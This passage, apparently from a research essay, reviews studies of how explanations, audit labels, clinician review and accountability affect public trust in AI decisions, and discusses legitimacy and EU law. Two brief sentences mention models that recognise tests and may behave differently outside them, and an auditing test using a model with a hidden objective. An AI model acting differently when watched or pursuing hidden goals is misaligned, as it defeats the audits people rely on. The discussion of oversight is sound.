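| Grade, procedure and individual grades | 2.77 | 3.89 |

Kizilcec concludes that a moderate amount of transparency is best for trust, at least among people who are disappointed with the result. Describing the procedure closed the gap in trust between disappointed learners and those who got the grade they expected. But about two-fifths of that change came from lower trust among learners who got the expected grade, rather than higher trust among disappointed learners. The six groups averaged only 17 people each, so the drop and some of the rise may be due to chance.

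The description may also have reassured learners without informing them. Few of them probably understood its mention of an "expectation maximization algorithm with a prior for class grades". It also told them that the system corrected for harsh graders, which was useful to know, though they had no way to check it.

The learners who saw the individual grades had the most evidence, but the disappointed ones among them reported the least trust. Kizilcec suggests that the extra detail confused them or drew their attention back to the bad result. Some of them may instead have found a good reason for distrust, such as graders who disagreed widely about the same essay. The experiment did not establish whether the final grades were fair, so it cannot show what level of transparency produces warranted trust. The description alone is probably better for calming students, though they also need the individual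 grades if they want to check a final grade.

### A stated reason or access to the algorithm

Governments can be transparent by opening an algorithm to inspection or by telling people the reason for a decision. Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, tested these separately in two scenarios: a refused visa, where officials have little discretion, and a suspicion of welfare fraud, where they have more. Explaining the decision had a stronger effect on trust than making the algorithm accessible. Some of the extra trust extended to the human decision-maker. However, the effects were not consistent across the scenarios, so it would be risky to assume they apply to tax or policing.

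It makes sense that a reason matters more to most people, since few could do anything with computer code. But access can benefit people who never use it, because journalists or researchers may find faults on their behalf. Fang and colleagues' (2025) replication of *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* suggests that some people value this. According to FORRT's catalogue of replications, it confirmed that explanations increase trust but found that access matters as well, so the catalogue records the outcome as mixed. *Is Algorithmic Accessibility Sufficient?* (Li and Sun, 2025) compared access with accountability in two survey experiments and found that accountability had the stronger effect on trust in both algorithms and officials.

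The type of explanation may matter less than its presence. *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (2025) reports two experiments with a mock version of a system the Dutch police use to make recommendations to the public. The first, with 717 people, compared explanations of the procedure, explanations of the reasons, and both. Every kind increased trust and made people more likely to follow the recommendation. The second, with 1,005 people, tested giving people specific instructions for getting the result they wanted, and the researchers again concluded that explanations in any form strengthen trust. They suggest that people may be responding to the government's effort to explain itself, whatever the explanation says. A future experiment could test this well by including an explanation with no content.

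Research of this kind often treats higher trust as the goal. ALGOPOL's *Research into Value-Sensitive and Transparent Algorithmization in the Police* (2021), for example, describes a study of how the Dutch police could strengthen trust in a tool that assesses reports of online fraud. Raising trust is a reasonable aim if the tool works well, but an explanation that would raise trust just as much in a bad tool gives the public little protection.

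In *Explaining Algorithms* (2026), Boulu-Reshef and Louafi surveyed representative samples of adults in France, Germany and Italy about six systems, in areas from health to online shopping. Adding a non-technical explanation to a neutral description made people slightly more willing to let the systems decide. The researchers estimate that this happened mainly because people came to view the systems more favourably, and less because their beliefs about the systems changed. If so, the explanations persuaded people more than they informed them. Worries about privacy remained even with the explanations.

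Explanations may do even less when people are making real choices. In *Algorithmic Transparency and Portfolio Choices*, Boulu-Reshef, Direr and Louafi (2026) studied people who received investment recommendations and concluded that explanations do not always lead people to follow advice. Phone users and first-time users of the service were more likely to accept the recommendation, whether or not they received the explanation.

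### What happens to the demand

Most of these experiments measured trust, satisfaction or reliance, not whether people still wanted an explanation or oversight afterwards, but their results suggest what could happen to that demand.

Explanations satisfy people for a good reason when people can use what they learn. In the chess and pension studies, people wanted to get better at a task, and the useful explanations helped them do so. A person refused a visa usually wants to know something else, such as whether the decision was correct or what to change before applying again. A short, accurate reason can be enough for that, even if most of the system stays opaque.

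An explanation can also lead people to stop asking how a system works and contest its decision instead. Given a plain claim to dispute, CK would probably have stopped asking about the algorithm, and she would have trusted the company less. An agency that judges its explanations by how much trust they create would count this as a failure, even though the explanation would have given her what she needed.

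The more worrying possibility is that an explanation placates people without giving them anything they can use. The diet app and Dutch police experiments suggest that this can happen, in which case organisations would have little reason to pay for accurate explanations when vague ones work as well. But the evidence comes mostly from situations with little at stake. Langer's participants became more demanding when the favour was larger, and people who have lost their benefits have a much stronger reason to notice that an explanation is empty.

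Researchers could distinguish these outcomes by issuing decisions that affect participants' pay, some of them deliberately wrong, and letting participants appeal for a small fee. Each participant would receive a real explanation, an empty one or none. Real explanations should reduce appeals against correct decisions and increase appeals against wrong ones. If empty explanations reduced both kinds of appeal, they would be discouraging justified appeals.

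## Trust in audits, certificates and human reviewers

People who receive an explanation usually cannot check whether it is true. CK needed a court and an expert to check what the credit company had told her, and few people have access to either. Most have to rely on someone else to examine an AI system before they encounter it, or to check its decisions as it makes them.

In an audit, someone other than the team that built a system checks it against stated criteria. The Digital Trust Label, developed by a Swiss non-profit foundation, is one way to inform the public about an audit. Companies apply voluntarily, and outside auditors check their products against 35 criteria covering security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users. A separate committee reviews the auditors' report. The company must fix any faults before it receives the label, which lasts three years and requires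 two audits in that time.

Customers see the label but not the audit behind it. *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) calls certifying bodies "trust surrogates" because customers can trust the institution instead of the AI. To trust the institution, customers have to believe that someone can examine the system, and that the auditor is competent to do so and independent enough to report bad results.

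### Where the chain breaks

Auditors can learn a lot about an AI system without knowing how it reaches its decisions, though people who think nobody can understand AI have an obvious reason to dismiss audits as mere show. To test a hiring system for sex discrimination, auditors can submit the same applications under men's and women's names and compare the results. Similarly, regulators approve some drugs based on trials even though nobody knows exactly how the drugs work.

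This kind of testing covers only the cases an auditor thinks to try. A model that recognises a test may also behave differently outside it, and Anthropic has found signs of test awareness in Claude. An audit therefore cannot guarantee how a large model will behave, as the fatalist argues, but it can still find problems.

A person who believes that nobody can change AI may accept that an auditor has found a serious fault and still expect the company to carry on as before.

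Overconfident beliefs about AI could distort how people respond to audits and certificates. People who think algorithms are always neutral will see no need for an audit. Those who think of ChatGPT as a database may trust a certificate too much, and people who are certain that a company has rigged its algorithm will probably suspect that it has paid off the auditor too.

### Experiments with labels

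Scharowski and colleagues interviewed 12 people and then surveyed 302 Swiss adults about the Digital Trust Label. Survey participants picked one high-stakes use of AI, such as medical diagnosis or hiring, and one low-stakes use, such as route planning. They rated their trust in each from 0 to 100, learned about the label, and rated the same systems again as if those systems had earned it.

The certification label raised average trust from 49 to 58 for the high-stakes systems and from 67 to 73 for the low-stakes ones. The increase was larger for the high-stakes systems, but people still trusted a certified high-stakes system less than an uncertified low-stakes one.

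The survey had no control group. Participants rated everything twice, and in between answered questions about whether a label would make them more likely to accept an AI's decision. They could easily have guessed what the researchers were looking for, so the true effect may be smaller.

Later research is mixed. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally did not affect trust in an AI system, but that trust rose among people who trusted the institution behind the seal. This would be expected if people's trust in the system depends on their trust in the auditor. It could also happen if some people are more trusting of both institutions and AI. Participants most wanted verification, although verification seals were the ones they understood least of those they saw.

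*Bridging the Communication Gap* (Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues, 2025) also found that the issuer mattered. It interviewed 16 people, mostly software developers and engineers, about labels modelled on the EU's energy labels for appliances. One said it was like shopping for a washing machine, "very consumer-friendly, if what it says is true". The main influences on their trust were the credibility of the labelling authority and how easy the label was to use. They disagreed about whether companies should be able to certify themselves. In Scharowski's sample of the Swiss public, by contrast, only 5% said a company should award a label, while 49% named the government and 37% a non-governmental organisation.

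A label can affect people who know very little about how it was assigned. For *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2026) showed 100 people in Germany and Austria pictures of imaginary smart fridges and voice assistants. Some products had a traffic-light label, whose colour showed how well they met the European Commission's seven criteria for trustworthy AI. Participants read a short description of the criteria but did not learn how these were combined into a colour. The label consisted only of three circles and did not name an auditor.

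Trust still rose steadily from red to green. Advertising slogans made no difference, which suggests participants weren't just responding to anything positive. But they had little information apart from the label, whereas a real shopper would also know the brand and price.

Participants trusted products with no label about as much as products with a yellow one. Under a voluntary scheme, a company that expects a red label would therefore do better not to apply. Scharowski and colleagues also noted that if a scheme has only one label, customers can't tell whether an unlabelled product failed its audit or never had one.

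Pfeuffer's experiment also comes closest to testing whether beliefs about AI make people disregard audit labels. The higher participants rated their own AI skills, the more a green label raised their trust and the more a red one lowered it. This is the opposite of what we would expect if people who think they understand AI saw no need for an auditor. People who were generally more inclined to trust AI also reacted more strongly to both colours.

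This is weak evidence against the prediction about overconfidence, because Pfeuffer did not test what participants knew. Participants with high ratings may have been well informed, and so better able to see why the seven criteria matter. The analysis was also exploratory, and the sample was small and 71% male.

People inclined to trust AI reacted more strongly, as one would expect if sceptics think labels are meaningless. But a sceptic may think that experts understand AI perfectly well and that companies abuse it. Neither Pfeuffer nor Scharowski and colleagues asked whether participants thought anyone could examine an AI system, the belief that fatalism should weaken most. A better experiment would ask this first, measure self-rated and tested knowledge, and then randomly vary who awarded the label. Fatalists should ignore the label whoever awarded it, while people who doubt only the auditor's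 independence should respond to labels from some issuers and not others.

### A doctor in the room

Human reviewers are a more familiar safeguard than audits. *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in a conjoint experiment with 3,000 American adults. Participants imagined visiting a clinic about a rash, where an AI would make an initial diagnosis from a photograph. Each made six choices between pairs of visits. The table shows how much each feature raised the chance that people would choose a visit.

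| Feature of the visit | Compared with | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | 32.5 |
| AI as good as a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | 24.8 |
| AI as good as a general practitioner | AI worse than a general practitioner | 19.1 |
| Clinician present | No clinician | 18.4 |
| AI trained on data representing the US population | No information about the data | 11.9 |
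| Approval by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | No FDA approval | 11.1 |
| Certification by the Mayo Clinic, a prestigious medical centre | No Mayo Clinic certification | 11.1 |
| Certification by the local hospital | No local certification | 7.8 |

People always chose one of two visits, so the average visit had a 50% chance of being chosen. Including a clinician raised that chance by 18.4 percentage points, from about 41% to about 59%. This is a relative increase of 45%, so the paper's phrase "18.4% more likely" understates the effect. When only one of the two visits included a clinician, people chose it about 68% of the time.

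Bracic and colleagues emphasise that the AI's performance mattered more than a clinician or any form of approval, but that depends on which levels of performance are compared. The 32.5-point gap is between an AI that beats specialists and one that is worse than an ordinary doctor, which few hospitals would knowingly buy. Improving the AI from the level of a general practitioner to better than a specialist added only 13.4 points, less than a clinician did.

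It is also unclear why people wanted a clinician. The researchers treat the clinician as a check on the AI, but the descriptions participants saw mentioned only whether a clinician was present. Some people may have wanted somebody to look at the rash directly, answer questions or write a prescription. Respondents to the Danish survey gave heavy weight to a physician being responsible for the decision, which suggests that some people may also have wanted somebody to hold to account.

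Zhu (2026), in *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, tested the effect of checking more directly by having 340 American patients compare labels for a smartwatch app that detects an irregular heartbeat. Some labels included a statement that the patient's own health care provider verified the results. Provider verification was one of four kinds of information that clearly increased trust, along with regulatory approval, high performance and what the AI added to usual care. Each made patients roughly 14 to 19% more likely to trust the device. The participants volunteered through a website that matches people with health research, so they may be more comfortable with medicine than most patients.

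People may like having a doctor involved without wanting the doctor's job to be checking an AI. *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education*, a survey of 524 American adults, asked which arrangement they would trust most in a complex case. About 63% chose a physician working alone, 27% chose a physician who diagnoses first and then consults AI, and only 8% chose an AI diagnosis checked by a physician. In the same survey, 81% were very or extremely concerned that future physicians would rely too heavily on AI. So the public seems aware of the main weakness of human review, which is that the reviewer may just agree with the machine.

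### Who should answer, and to whom

People may want someone to answer for an AI system as well as someone to check it. In an experiment in China, 978 people imagined being due a welfare payment, with the amount calculated by a private company's AI system and confirmed by staff at the social security office. The researchers varied who had to answer for the decision (the AI system, its developers or the officials who used it) and to whom (political leaders, experts or citizens).

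Participants rated trust, fairness and acceptance on seven-point scales. They preferred officials to be accountable for the decision, and gave the lowest ratings when the AI itself was accountable. Trust was about 0.3 points higher with officials than with developers, perhaps because officials are the people applicants deal with.

Participants also preferred that whoever was responsible should answer to citizens. Trust was about 0.12 points higher when they answered to citizens than when they answered to political leaders, and 0.18 points higher than when they answered to experts. The researchers had expected accountability to experts to produce more trust than accountability to citizens, because few citizens could question a developer about an algorithm. They suggest that people in China may see experts as close to the government. If so, participants cared more about independence than about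 competence, which is a difficulty for auditing because auditors need both.

These differences are very small, and nothing went wrong in the scenario. People who had lost a payment might care much more about who is accountable to whom. The results also exclude 578 recruits, about a third of the total, who could not correctly identify who was accountable to whom just after reading about it. Outside an experiment, many people would probably never notice such arrangements.

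The preference for accountability to citizens also appears outside China and in areas other than AI. *Do political and social accountability arrangements increase citizens' legitimacy perceptions?* (2024) reports an experiment with 1,574 people in the Netherlands in which accountability to citizens made public organisations seem more legitimate.

### Trust in the overseers

Americans who want AI regulated mostly doubt that their government can do it. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a February 2026 survey of 5,119 American adults, in which 67% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. About six in ten lacked confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. At least a quarter of Americans must lack confidence in both, and the share could be more than half.

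The overall change since 2024 is small, but the parties changed much more, with Republicans and Democrats swapping places after the change of president, according to the Pew Research Center, which ran both surveys. The table includes people who lean towards each party.

| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 70% | 61% |
| Democrats | 54% | 74% |

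This pattern suggests that many people were judging who was in office. A belief about whether AI can be understood seems unlikely to rise among Democrats and fall among Republicans at the same time. A government certificate could therefore gain or lose much of the public's trust after an election, even if the same inspectors do the same work.

FDA approval made people more willing to choose an AI-assisted visit, even though the FDA is part of a government that most Americans do not trust to regulate AI. People may trust an agency with a long record of approving medical products more than "the government" in general. They may also think approval from a regulator they doubt is better than none, since the alternative in the experiment was an AI without FDA approval. Bracic and colleagues finished their survey on 1 January 2025, before the change of president, so FDA approval may now reassure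 Democrats less and Republicans more.

The Mayo Clinic's certificate had the same effect as the FDA's. This shows that a respected institution outside government can also reassure the public, which is encouraging for people who distrust both government and AI companies. But the Mayo Clinic earned its reputation by treating patients. Few organisations that audit hiring or credit systems have a comparable reputation, and a new one would have to earn it through work that most people cannot judge.

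The Swiss participants who wanted the government to award labels did not necessarily trust it either, and may have thought it was the least bad option.

### Reassurance without safety

Labels and human reviewers may make people feel safer without making them safer. The Digital Trust Label, for example, has no criterion for accuracy, so a labeled AI could keep medical records secure, treat all users alike and still misdiagnose many of them. About half of Scharowski's participants picked medical diagnosis as their high-stakes system, and their trust in it rose after they learned of the label. Some interviewees saw this problem and warned of "blind trust". Only 55% of survey participants thought the label addressed their concerns about AI.

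In *Certified But Imperfect*, a study with 644 participants, people used an AI to identify bacterial infestations. Certificates at first increased their trust and made them less vigilant, but these effects faded once they had used the system, according to a summary in OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*.

Experience may therefore correct false reassurance among people who use a system repeatedly and can see its mistakes. It protects a loan applicant much less, because the applicant encounters the system once and never learns whether its decision was right.

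Human reviewers may be no more reliable. Scientific American reported an experiment in which a warning made people more likely to check an AI's summaries of sources, but did not significantly change how often they checked its answers to maths problems. Some participants said they trusted AI at maths, and others blamed the time limit, which the researchers had set to imitate real deadlines.

Bracic and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians have a limited ability to oversee medical AI. In the University of Michigan's *Patients willing to accept AI as long as doctor is nearby*, Nicholson Price, one of the researchers, warns hospitals not to assume that clinicians will have the time, training or skill to oversee it at every appointment. If they don't, patients who choose a visit because a clinician is there may be relying on a check that doesn't happen.

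The safeguards that reassure people most may not protect them best. Certification by the local hospital had the smallest effect of the three kinds of approval, although a local review can show whether an AI works with that hospital's patients and equipment. Patients in Zhu's study responded strongly to regulatory approval, but less to whether the app's makers would look for faults in advance or wait for problems to appear.

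Labels can still be useful. A company that wants the Digital Trust Label has to fix the faults auditors find, which can make a product safer even for customers who have never heard of the label. Customers who prefer labelled products also give companies a reason to be audited, even if those customers know little about the criteria. The objection to labels is strongest when the criteria are vague or leave out the main danger.

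Measuring trust does not show whether a safeguard works. The products in Scharowski's, Pfeuffer's and Bracic's studies were hypothetical, so no audit could have made them safer. A better test would be to plant known faults and count how many the auditor or reviewer finds. A hospital could mix wrong AI diagnoses into old cases, ask its doctors to review them, and record how often they overrule the AI when it is wrong and when it is right. Anthropic tested an automated auditor in much the same way, using a model with a hidden objective.

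Publishing such results would help people who cannot judge a model for themselves. They would still have to trust whoever ran the test, but they would have evidence of how competent the auditor is. A low score might lead them to distrust a certificate they would otherwise have trusted, and that distrust would be justified.

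## What makes oversight of opaque AI legitimate

People can be reassured about a dangerous system by an official certificate, or reject a sound one because they distrust the officials behind it. Political theorists therefore distinguish perceived legitimacy, which an authority has if people accept it as rightful, from normative legitimacy, which it has if it deserves that acceptance. Enoch's *On Estlund's democratic authority* sets out one definition of normative legitimacy, on which a state is legitimate if the process that produced its commands makes it permissible for the state to issue and enforce them.

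People can be wrong about whether a system deserves their acceptance. Suppose two towns use software to check claims for housing benefit. In Northtown, the software applies an unlawful rule, but residents accept it because its letters are polite, payments usually arrive on time, and they assume somebody has checked it. In Southtown, the rule is lawful, the elected council debated the software in public, and officials quickly correct mistakes, but most residents reject it because of a rumour that it marks down people with foreign names.

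Real governments can benefit from the kind of acceptance found in Northtown. Abiri cites research in China which found that legal form alone made people regard policies as more legitimate, even without guaranteed rights or independent courts. This was true even of online censorship.

Surveys and experiments about AI almost always measure acceptance, so a government can use them to learn whether people will tolerate a system, but not whether they should.

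### The duty to give reasons

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, Lazar (2022) argues that those who govern others with AI owe them explanations. Whoever controls the software that informs bail decisions or ranks social media posts can shape the lives of people who have no comparable influence over them. Lazar sees this as a problem even when the power is used well, because it exposes people to wrongful interference, places some citizens above others and takes decisions out of the community's hands. Good results are therefore not enough for Lazar. The powerful must also follow proper procedures and have a right to their power, which in a democracy comes from the public's authorisation.

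People cannot enforce these conditions if they cannot find out whether the powerful meet them. Lazar imagines a town that appoints 100 litter constables. A computer picks them at random, notifies them directly and keeps no record. One of them orders a passer-by to pick up some litter that she did not drop. She cannot tell whether the constable is genuine, and Lazar doubts that the order gives her any reason to obey even if the constable is. The town failed to give the constables authority because it appointed them in secret.

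Lazar concludes that reasonably competent citizens must be able to determine whether those who govern them do so properly. The powerful owe explanations mainly to the political community as a whole, so they do not have to explain every decision to everyone it affects, as long as they could if asked. Citizens need to know such things as which rules and data a system uses, whether it treats similar people alike, whether a trivial change in the data would have reversed a decision, and who authorised it. They do not need to know what happens inside a neural network.

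One of Lazar's examples is Robodebt, an automated system that sent thousands of Australians demands to repay welfare benefits. It averaged people's income over time, so someone who had worked for only part of the year could appear to have earned money while claiming benefits. A class action later revealed this rule, which Lazar says the system should not have applied. Averaging is easy to understand, so the government could have explained the rule without any advance in interpretability research.

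The example of the litter constables is a less convincing argument for explaining decisions. A badge would solve the passer-by's problem without telling her how constables choose whom to stop. Similarly, a published law could establish whose authority an AI system acts under without explaining its decisions.

Lazar compares a community that relies on models nobody understands to a person who makes every choice by horoscope and happens to do well. That person is less self-determining than someone who understands why the same choices were right, and Lazar thinks the community is in a similar position. But horoscopes have no record of being right. A community that relies on a model because it has passed good tests has a reason to do so, even if nobody understands how the model works.

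Some political theorists object to the kind of reasons that machine learning provides. They argue that a public official should connect a decision to the law and the facts of the case, whereas a model may flag a claimant for fraud because she resembles earlier claimants who cheated. Humans also generalise, as when a loan officer turns down someone with an unstable job because of what usually happens to such borrowers. But the officer can name the fact that counted against the applicant, who can then dispute it.

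Müller (2025) argues in *Deep opacity in AI* that someone who asks why her bank refused her a credit card wants a justification, which a complete account of what happened inside the computer might not contain. Müller thinks explainable AI should currently aim to help the people who use a system explain the decisions they base on it. On this view, a bank that could find out the reasons but tells customers only that the system has decided is using its technology to avoid justifying its decision.

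Abiri also recommends giving reasons, but on the grounds that people tend to resist power when they cannot follow its reasons. Abiri argues that the rules for AI should come from institutions people already recognise, in familiar forms, and that people should be able to get an impartial review. But Abiri doubts that good procedures are enough on their own. For example, Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's decisions about posts, may make those decisions less arbitrary, but it doesn't give a private company the right to so much power over public speech.

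Abiri's argument is about perceived legitimacy, so experiments could refute it by showing that giving people reasons does not make them more accepting. Under Lazar's argument, governments would have to give reasons even if nobody cared, so such experiments could not refute it. If acceptance is the goal, an empty explanation that placates people works as well as a true one. Abiri recognises this danger and warns of "legitimacy-washing", in which organisations display policies and review boards that change little.

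### Are reliable results enough?

The opposing view is that people mainly need correct decisions and experts who can confirm them. Most passengers could not follow an explanation of an aircraft's autopilot, and they are better off relying on engineers and safety records than on their own judgment. Explanations can also do harm by raising trust without improving understanding. On this view, an opaque system with a proven record and competent inspectors deserves more acceptance than a transparent one that makes more mistakes.

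Lazar replies that this argument would also justify a wise and kindly dictator. People can tolerate opacity in medicine because trials show whether a treatment works, and because patients have good reasons to trust their doctors, who also want them to recover. These conditions are often missing elsewhere, which may partly explain why the British citizens' juries accepted unexplained systems more readily in health care than in criminal justice. Accuracy can also be impossible to check. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail because a model predicts that he would be rearrested, nobody will know whether the prediction was right. Researchers can learn something from the defendants whom judges release, but judges rarely release those they consider most dangerous.

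The best reply to Lazar is that experts are better than the public at catching errors, but this is true only of some errors. An inspector with access to Robodebt could have found the averaging rule quickly, whereas many claimants might have read about it without seeing anything wrong. But claimants knew when they had worked, and the inspector didn't. If the government had told them what income the system assumed they had earned in each period, they could have corrected it. Because experts are better at finding bad rules and the people affected are better at finding wrong facts about themselves, a government that relies on only one group will miss errors.

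The comparison with a dictator is also weaker when an elected parliament has chosen the system and can withdraw it. Some political theorists think opaque tools can be legitimate on roughly these terms, if the government publishes its reasons for adopting them and keeps automated systems out of appeals.

This compromise is sensible only if the appeal is a fresh decision. An official who sees only an unexplained risk score cannot tell whether it is wrong and will probably confirm it. A fresh decision takes more time, so a government that adopted the system to save money will be tempted to skip it.

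Full publicity can also help people cheat. Lazar accepts that those in power may sometimes explain a system privately to elected representatives, for example when businesses could use the details to manipulate a search engine. The Court of Justice has a similar solution for trade secrets, which companies must show to a regulator or a court. In both cases, the public has to trust whoever sees the explanation, and many people don't trust the overseers of AI.

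### Preferences that rest on false beliefs

A government that gives good reasons still has to decide what to do when the public's wishes rest on mistakes. Often people are mistaken only about how to achieve a worthwhile goal. For example, someone who thinks ChatGPT looks up its answers in a database might want a law that makes companies correct false entries about people. Companies could not follow that law as written, but it is reasonable to want them to address false statements.

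As the debate about double standards showed, a demand can also be sound even if people make it for a poor reason.

Southtown's council has a harder problem, because many residents would drop their objection if they knew the rumour was false. The council shouldn't abolish a fair system because of the rumour, but it can't ignore the rumour either, because families who believe it may not claim money they are entitled to. The council could submit identical test claims under different names and publish the results. If residents still objected, they would probably have another reason, such as not wanting a computer to judge their family's needs, and the council should take that seriously.

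False beliefs can also keep people from making demands. If people don't ask for bias tests because they think algorithms are always neutral, their silence doesn't show that they would accept a biased system.

The simplest way for governments to deal with these problems is to follow public opinion as measured by polls. This treats everyone's view equally and doesn't let officials decide whose beliefs are good enough to count. The main drawback is that policy will reflect the public's mistakes and flaws in the questionnaire, such as asking whether people want regulation without saying what kind.

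The government could instead correct people's beliefs first. Abiri recommends regular, "non-promotional" introductions to how AI tools work, where organisations use them and who governs them. The aim would be to give people a shared vocabulary for public argument, not to make everyone a technical expert. Abiri also warns against treating resistance as ignorance, since people may object that nobody has authorised a system or that they have no way to challenge it.

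The main risk is that education turns into persuasion. Abiri's list of suitable teachers includes companies, which have an interest in making their products sound safe. A public agency that has already bought a system has a similar interest. It could mislead people without saying anything false, for example by explaining at length how the system works but never mentioning how often it fails.

The organisers should therefore judge a programme by whether people can answer factual questions about AI afterwards, not by whether they like AI more. They could also let critics of the system help write the material. There is little reason to expect better knowledge to make people more accepting, since Americans who scored well on the Future of Life Institute's test were more cautious about advanced AI than low scorers.

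Even honest teachers can be wrong or out of date. In 2019, a public campaign could have taught that algorithms don't reason as intelligently as humans, which was an assumption in the Dutch survey of misconceptions. A campaign that taught this today would spread a doubtful claim with the state's authority.

Deliberation by informed citizens reduces this risk because participants can question witnesses who disagree with one another. It also suits decisions that involve trade-offs, such as how much accuracy to give up for an explanation. Abiri adds that participants should be representative, that their materials should be public, and that officials should adopt the recommendations or justify rejecting them.

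But only a few people can take part in deliberation, and everyone else has to trust their judgment. A Southtown resident who believes the rumour won't change her mind just because 18 strangers spent a week studying the software. Deliberation can therefore strengthen a policy's claim to normative legitimacy while doing little for its perceived legitimacy.

Delegating decisions to trusted experts asks even less of the public. It works well for factual questions, such as how often a system wrongly flags honest claimants, but experts have no special authority over how many wrong accusations are acceptable. Lazar points out that designing a system involves many small value judgments, which stay hidden if people look only at its results. Delegation makes it easy for experts to make these judgments without anyone noticing. It also may not avoid the problem of false public beliefs, since people might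 trust an expert body because they wrongly think it tests every system.

Governments should therefore give the public's preferences a lot of weight on what AI should be used for and which risks are worth taking, but much less on how systems work. A council could ask experts to measure a system's errors and a citizens' jury to recommend how many are tolerable, then have elected members make the decision and be accountable for it. This would be slow and expensive, so it makes sense only for systems that can seriously affect people's lives.

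### What European law provides

EU law gives people some of what they ask for. The GDPR entitles people who are subject to certain automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In CK's case, the Court of Justice of the European Union compared several language versions of this phrase. The Dutch version suggests that the information must be useful, the Romanian that it must be relevant, and the English that it must be intelligible and have some value. The Court treated these meanings as complementary, so companies can't choose whichever is easiest to satisfy.

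The Court held that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data, so a plausible justification that played no part in the decision would not be enough. The right can therefore help protect people from empty or invented explanations, provided somebody can check them.

The Court sees the right mainly as a way to contest decisions, so it starts from the person affected, whereas Lazar starts from the political community. The ruling gives CK a right to know how the company's automated assessment found her not creditworthy, but it doesn't entitle an unaffected citizen to know how the company scores everyone else.

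The ruling is also harder to follow for complex systems. Dun & Bradstreet had a formula, so it could describe the principles it had applied. A company that uses a large neural network may not know what principles the network applied. It can still tell people how far different data would have changed the result, as the Court suggested, by changing the data and running the system again. This would give applicants accurate and useful information without anyone having to examine the network's inner workings. But many different changes might have reversed a refusal, and a company could mention only those that make it look reasonable.

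Credit companies might also try to avoid the GDPR's rules by arguing that they only calculate a score and that somebody else makes the decision. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Court largely ruled out this argument in 2023, when it held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into a contract.

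The GDPR's special rules apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing, which leaves out many cases in which a person makes the final decision. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, covers some of these. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The person affected can then obtain a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Some people refused something by a computer may still not be covered, because a simple formula written by hand may not count as AI under the Act.

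The start date for Article 86 is less clear. The Act's general start date was 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for systems used in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services. However, SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* warns against assuming that every deadline has moved. The delay covers only the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a literal reading it has applied since 2 August 2026.

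A company could still argue that the right has no practical effect yet, because Article 86 covers only high-risk systems and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk have been postponed. An applicant could answer that Article 86 refers directly to a list of uses in one of the Act's annexes, and that this list already exists. Both arguments are plausible, so a job applicant rejected on an AI system's recommendation in 2026 cannot count on Article 86 until a court or the legislature settles the matter.

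The table compares several public demands with what EU law offers. Many of the surveys behind these demands were American, so Europeans' priorities may differ somewhat.

| Demand | What EU law offers | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| An explanation of a decision | The GDPR's right to information and Article 86 | People usually have to ask, and it is unclear whether Article 86 has any effect before December 2027 |
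| A person who takes responsibility | Human intervention in some automated decisions | The reviewer may simply agree with the system |
| Safety checks before use | The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems | These duties start in December 2027 for many important uses |
| No AI in certain decisions | The GDPR's right not to be subject to some fully automated decisions | Contracts, consent and national laws can all create exceptions |

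People already have GDPR rights that they must exercise themselves, but because of the delay, many of the checks that would protect them without any effort on their part will start later.

### People who never ask

This combination is particularly unhelpful to resigned people, who have to believe that asking for an explanation after a refusal is worth the trouble. CK's experience would not encourage them, and few people would persist as long as she did over a contract worth €10 a month. An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had not given her enough information, and its decision became final. Vienna's city authorities then refused to enforce it because they thought the company had done enough, although it had told her nothing new since the ruling. She went to court again. The Court of Justice ruled in February 2025, more than five years after she had won, and according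 to its press release, the national court still had to decide the dispute.

Overconfident people have a different reason not to ask for an explanation. Someone who is sure that a company refused her because she had recently moved house sees no need for one, even if the real reason was an error she could have corrected. Article 86 also depends on what people believe, because it covers decisions that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Someone who assumes that the computer must be fair may never suspect such harm.

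These people can still benefit when others use their rights. The Court's interpretation of the GDPR binds other national courts that face a similar question, so CK's persistence may help people who have never heard of her. Companies that know any customer could demand an explanation also have a reason to keep records and avoid rules they would be embarrassed to explain. This resembles Lazar's view that the powerful must be able to explain themselves, even if most people never ask.

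That benefit is less certain when mistakes affect only one person. CK's case could establish what every company has to explain, but it couldn't correct another customer's wrong date of birth. Someone has to notice that mistake, and the customer is most likely to.

Companies could help by sending a short reason with every serious refusal, even if nobody asks for one. The GDPR already requires them to tell people about automated decisions and the logic behind them without being asked, but they can do this in a general notice that is easy to ignore. A letter saying that the applicant would have been accepted with a different payment history is much harder to ignore. It could show the overconfident person that moving house had nothing to do with the refusal, and it would spare the resigned person the effort of asking. She still might not appeal, because she may understand the reason and expect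 to lose anyway.

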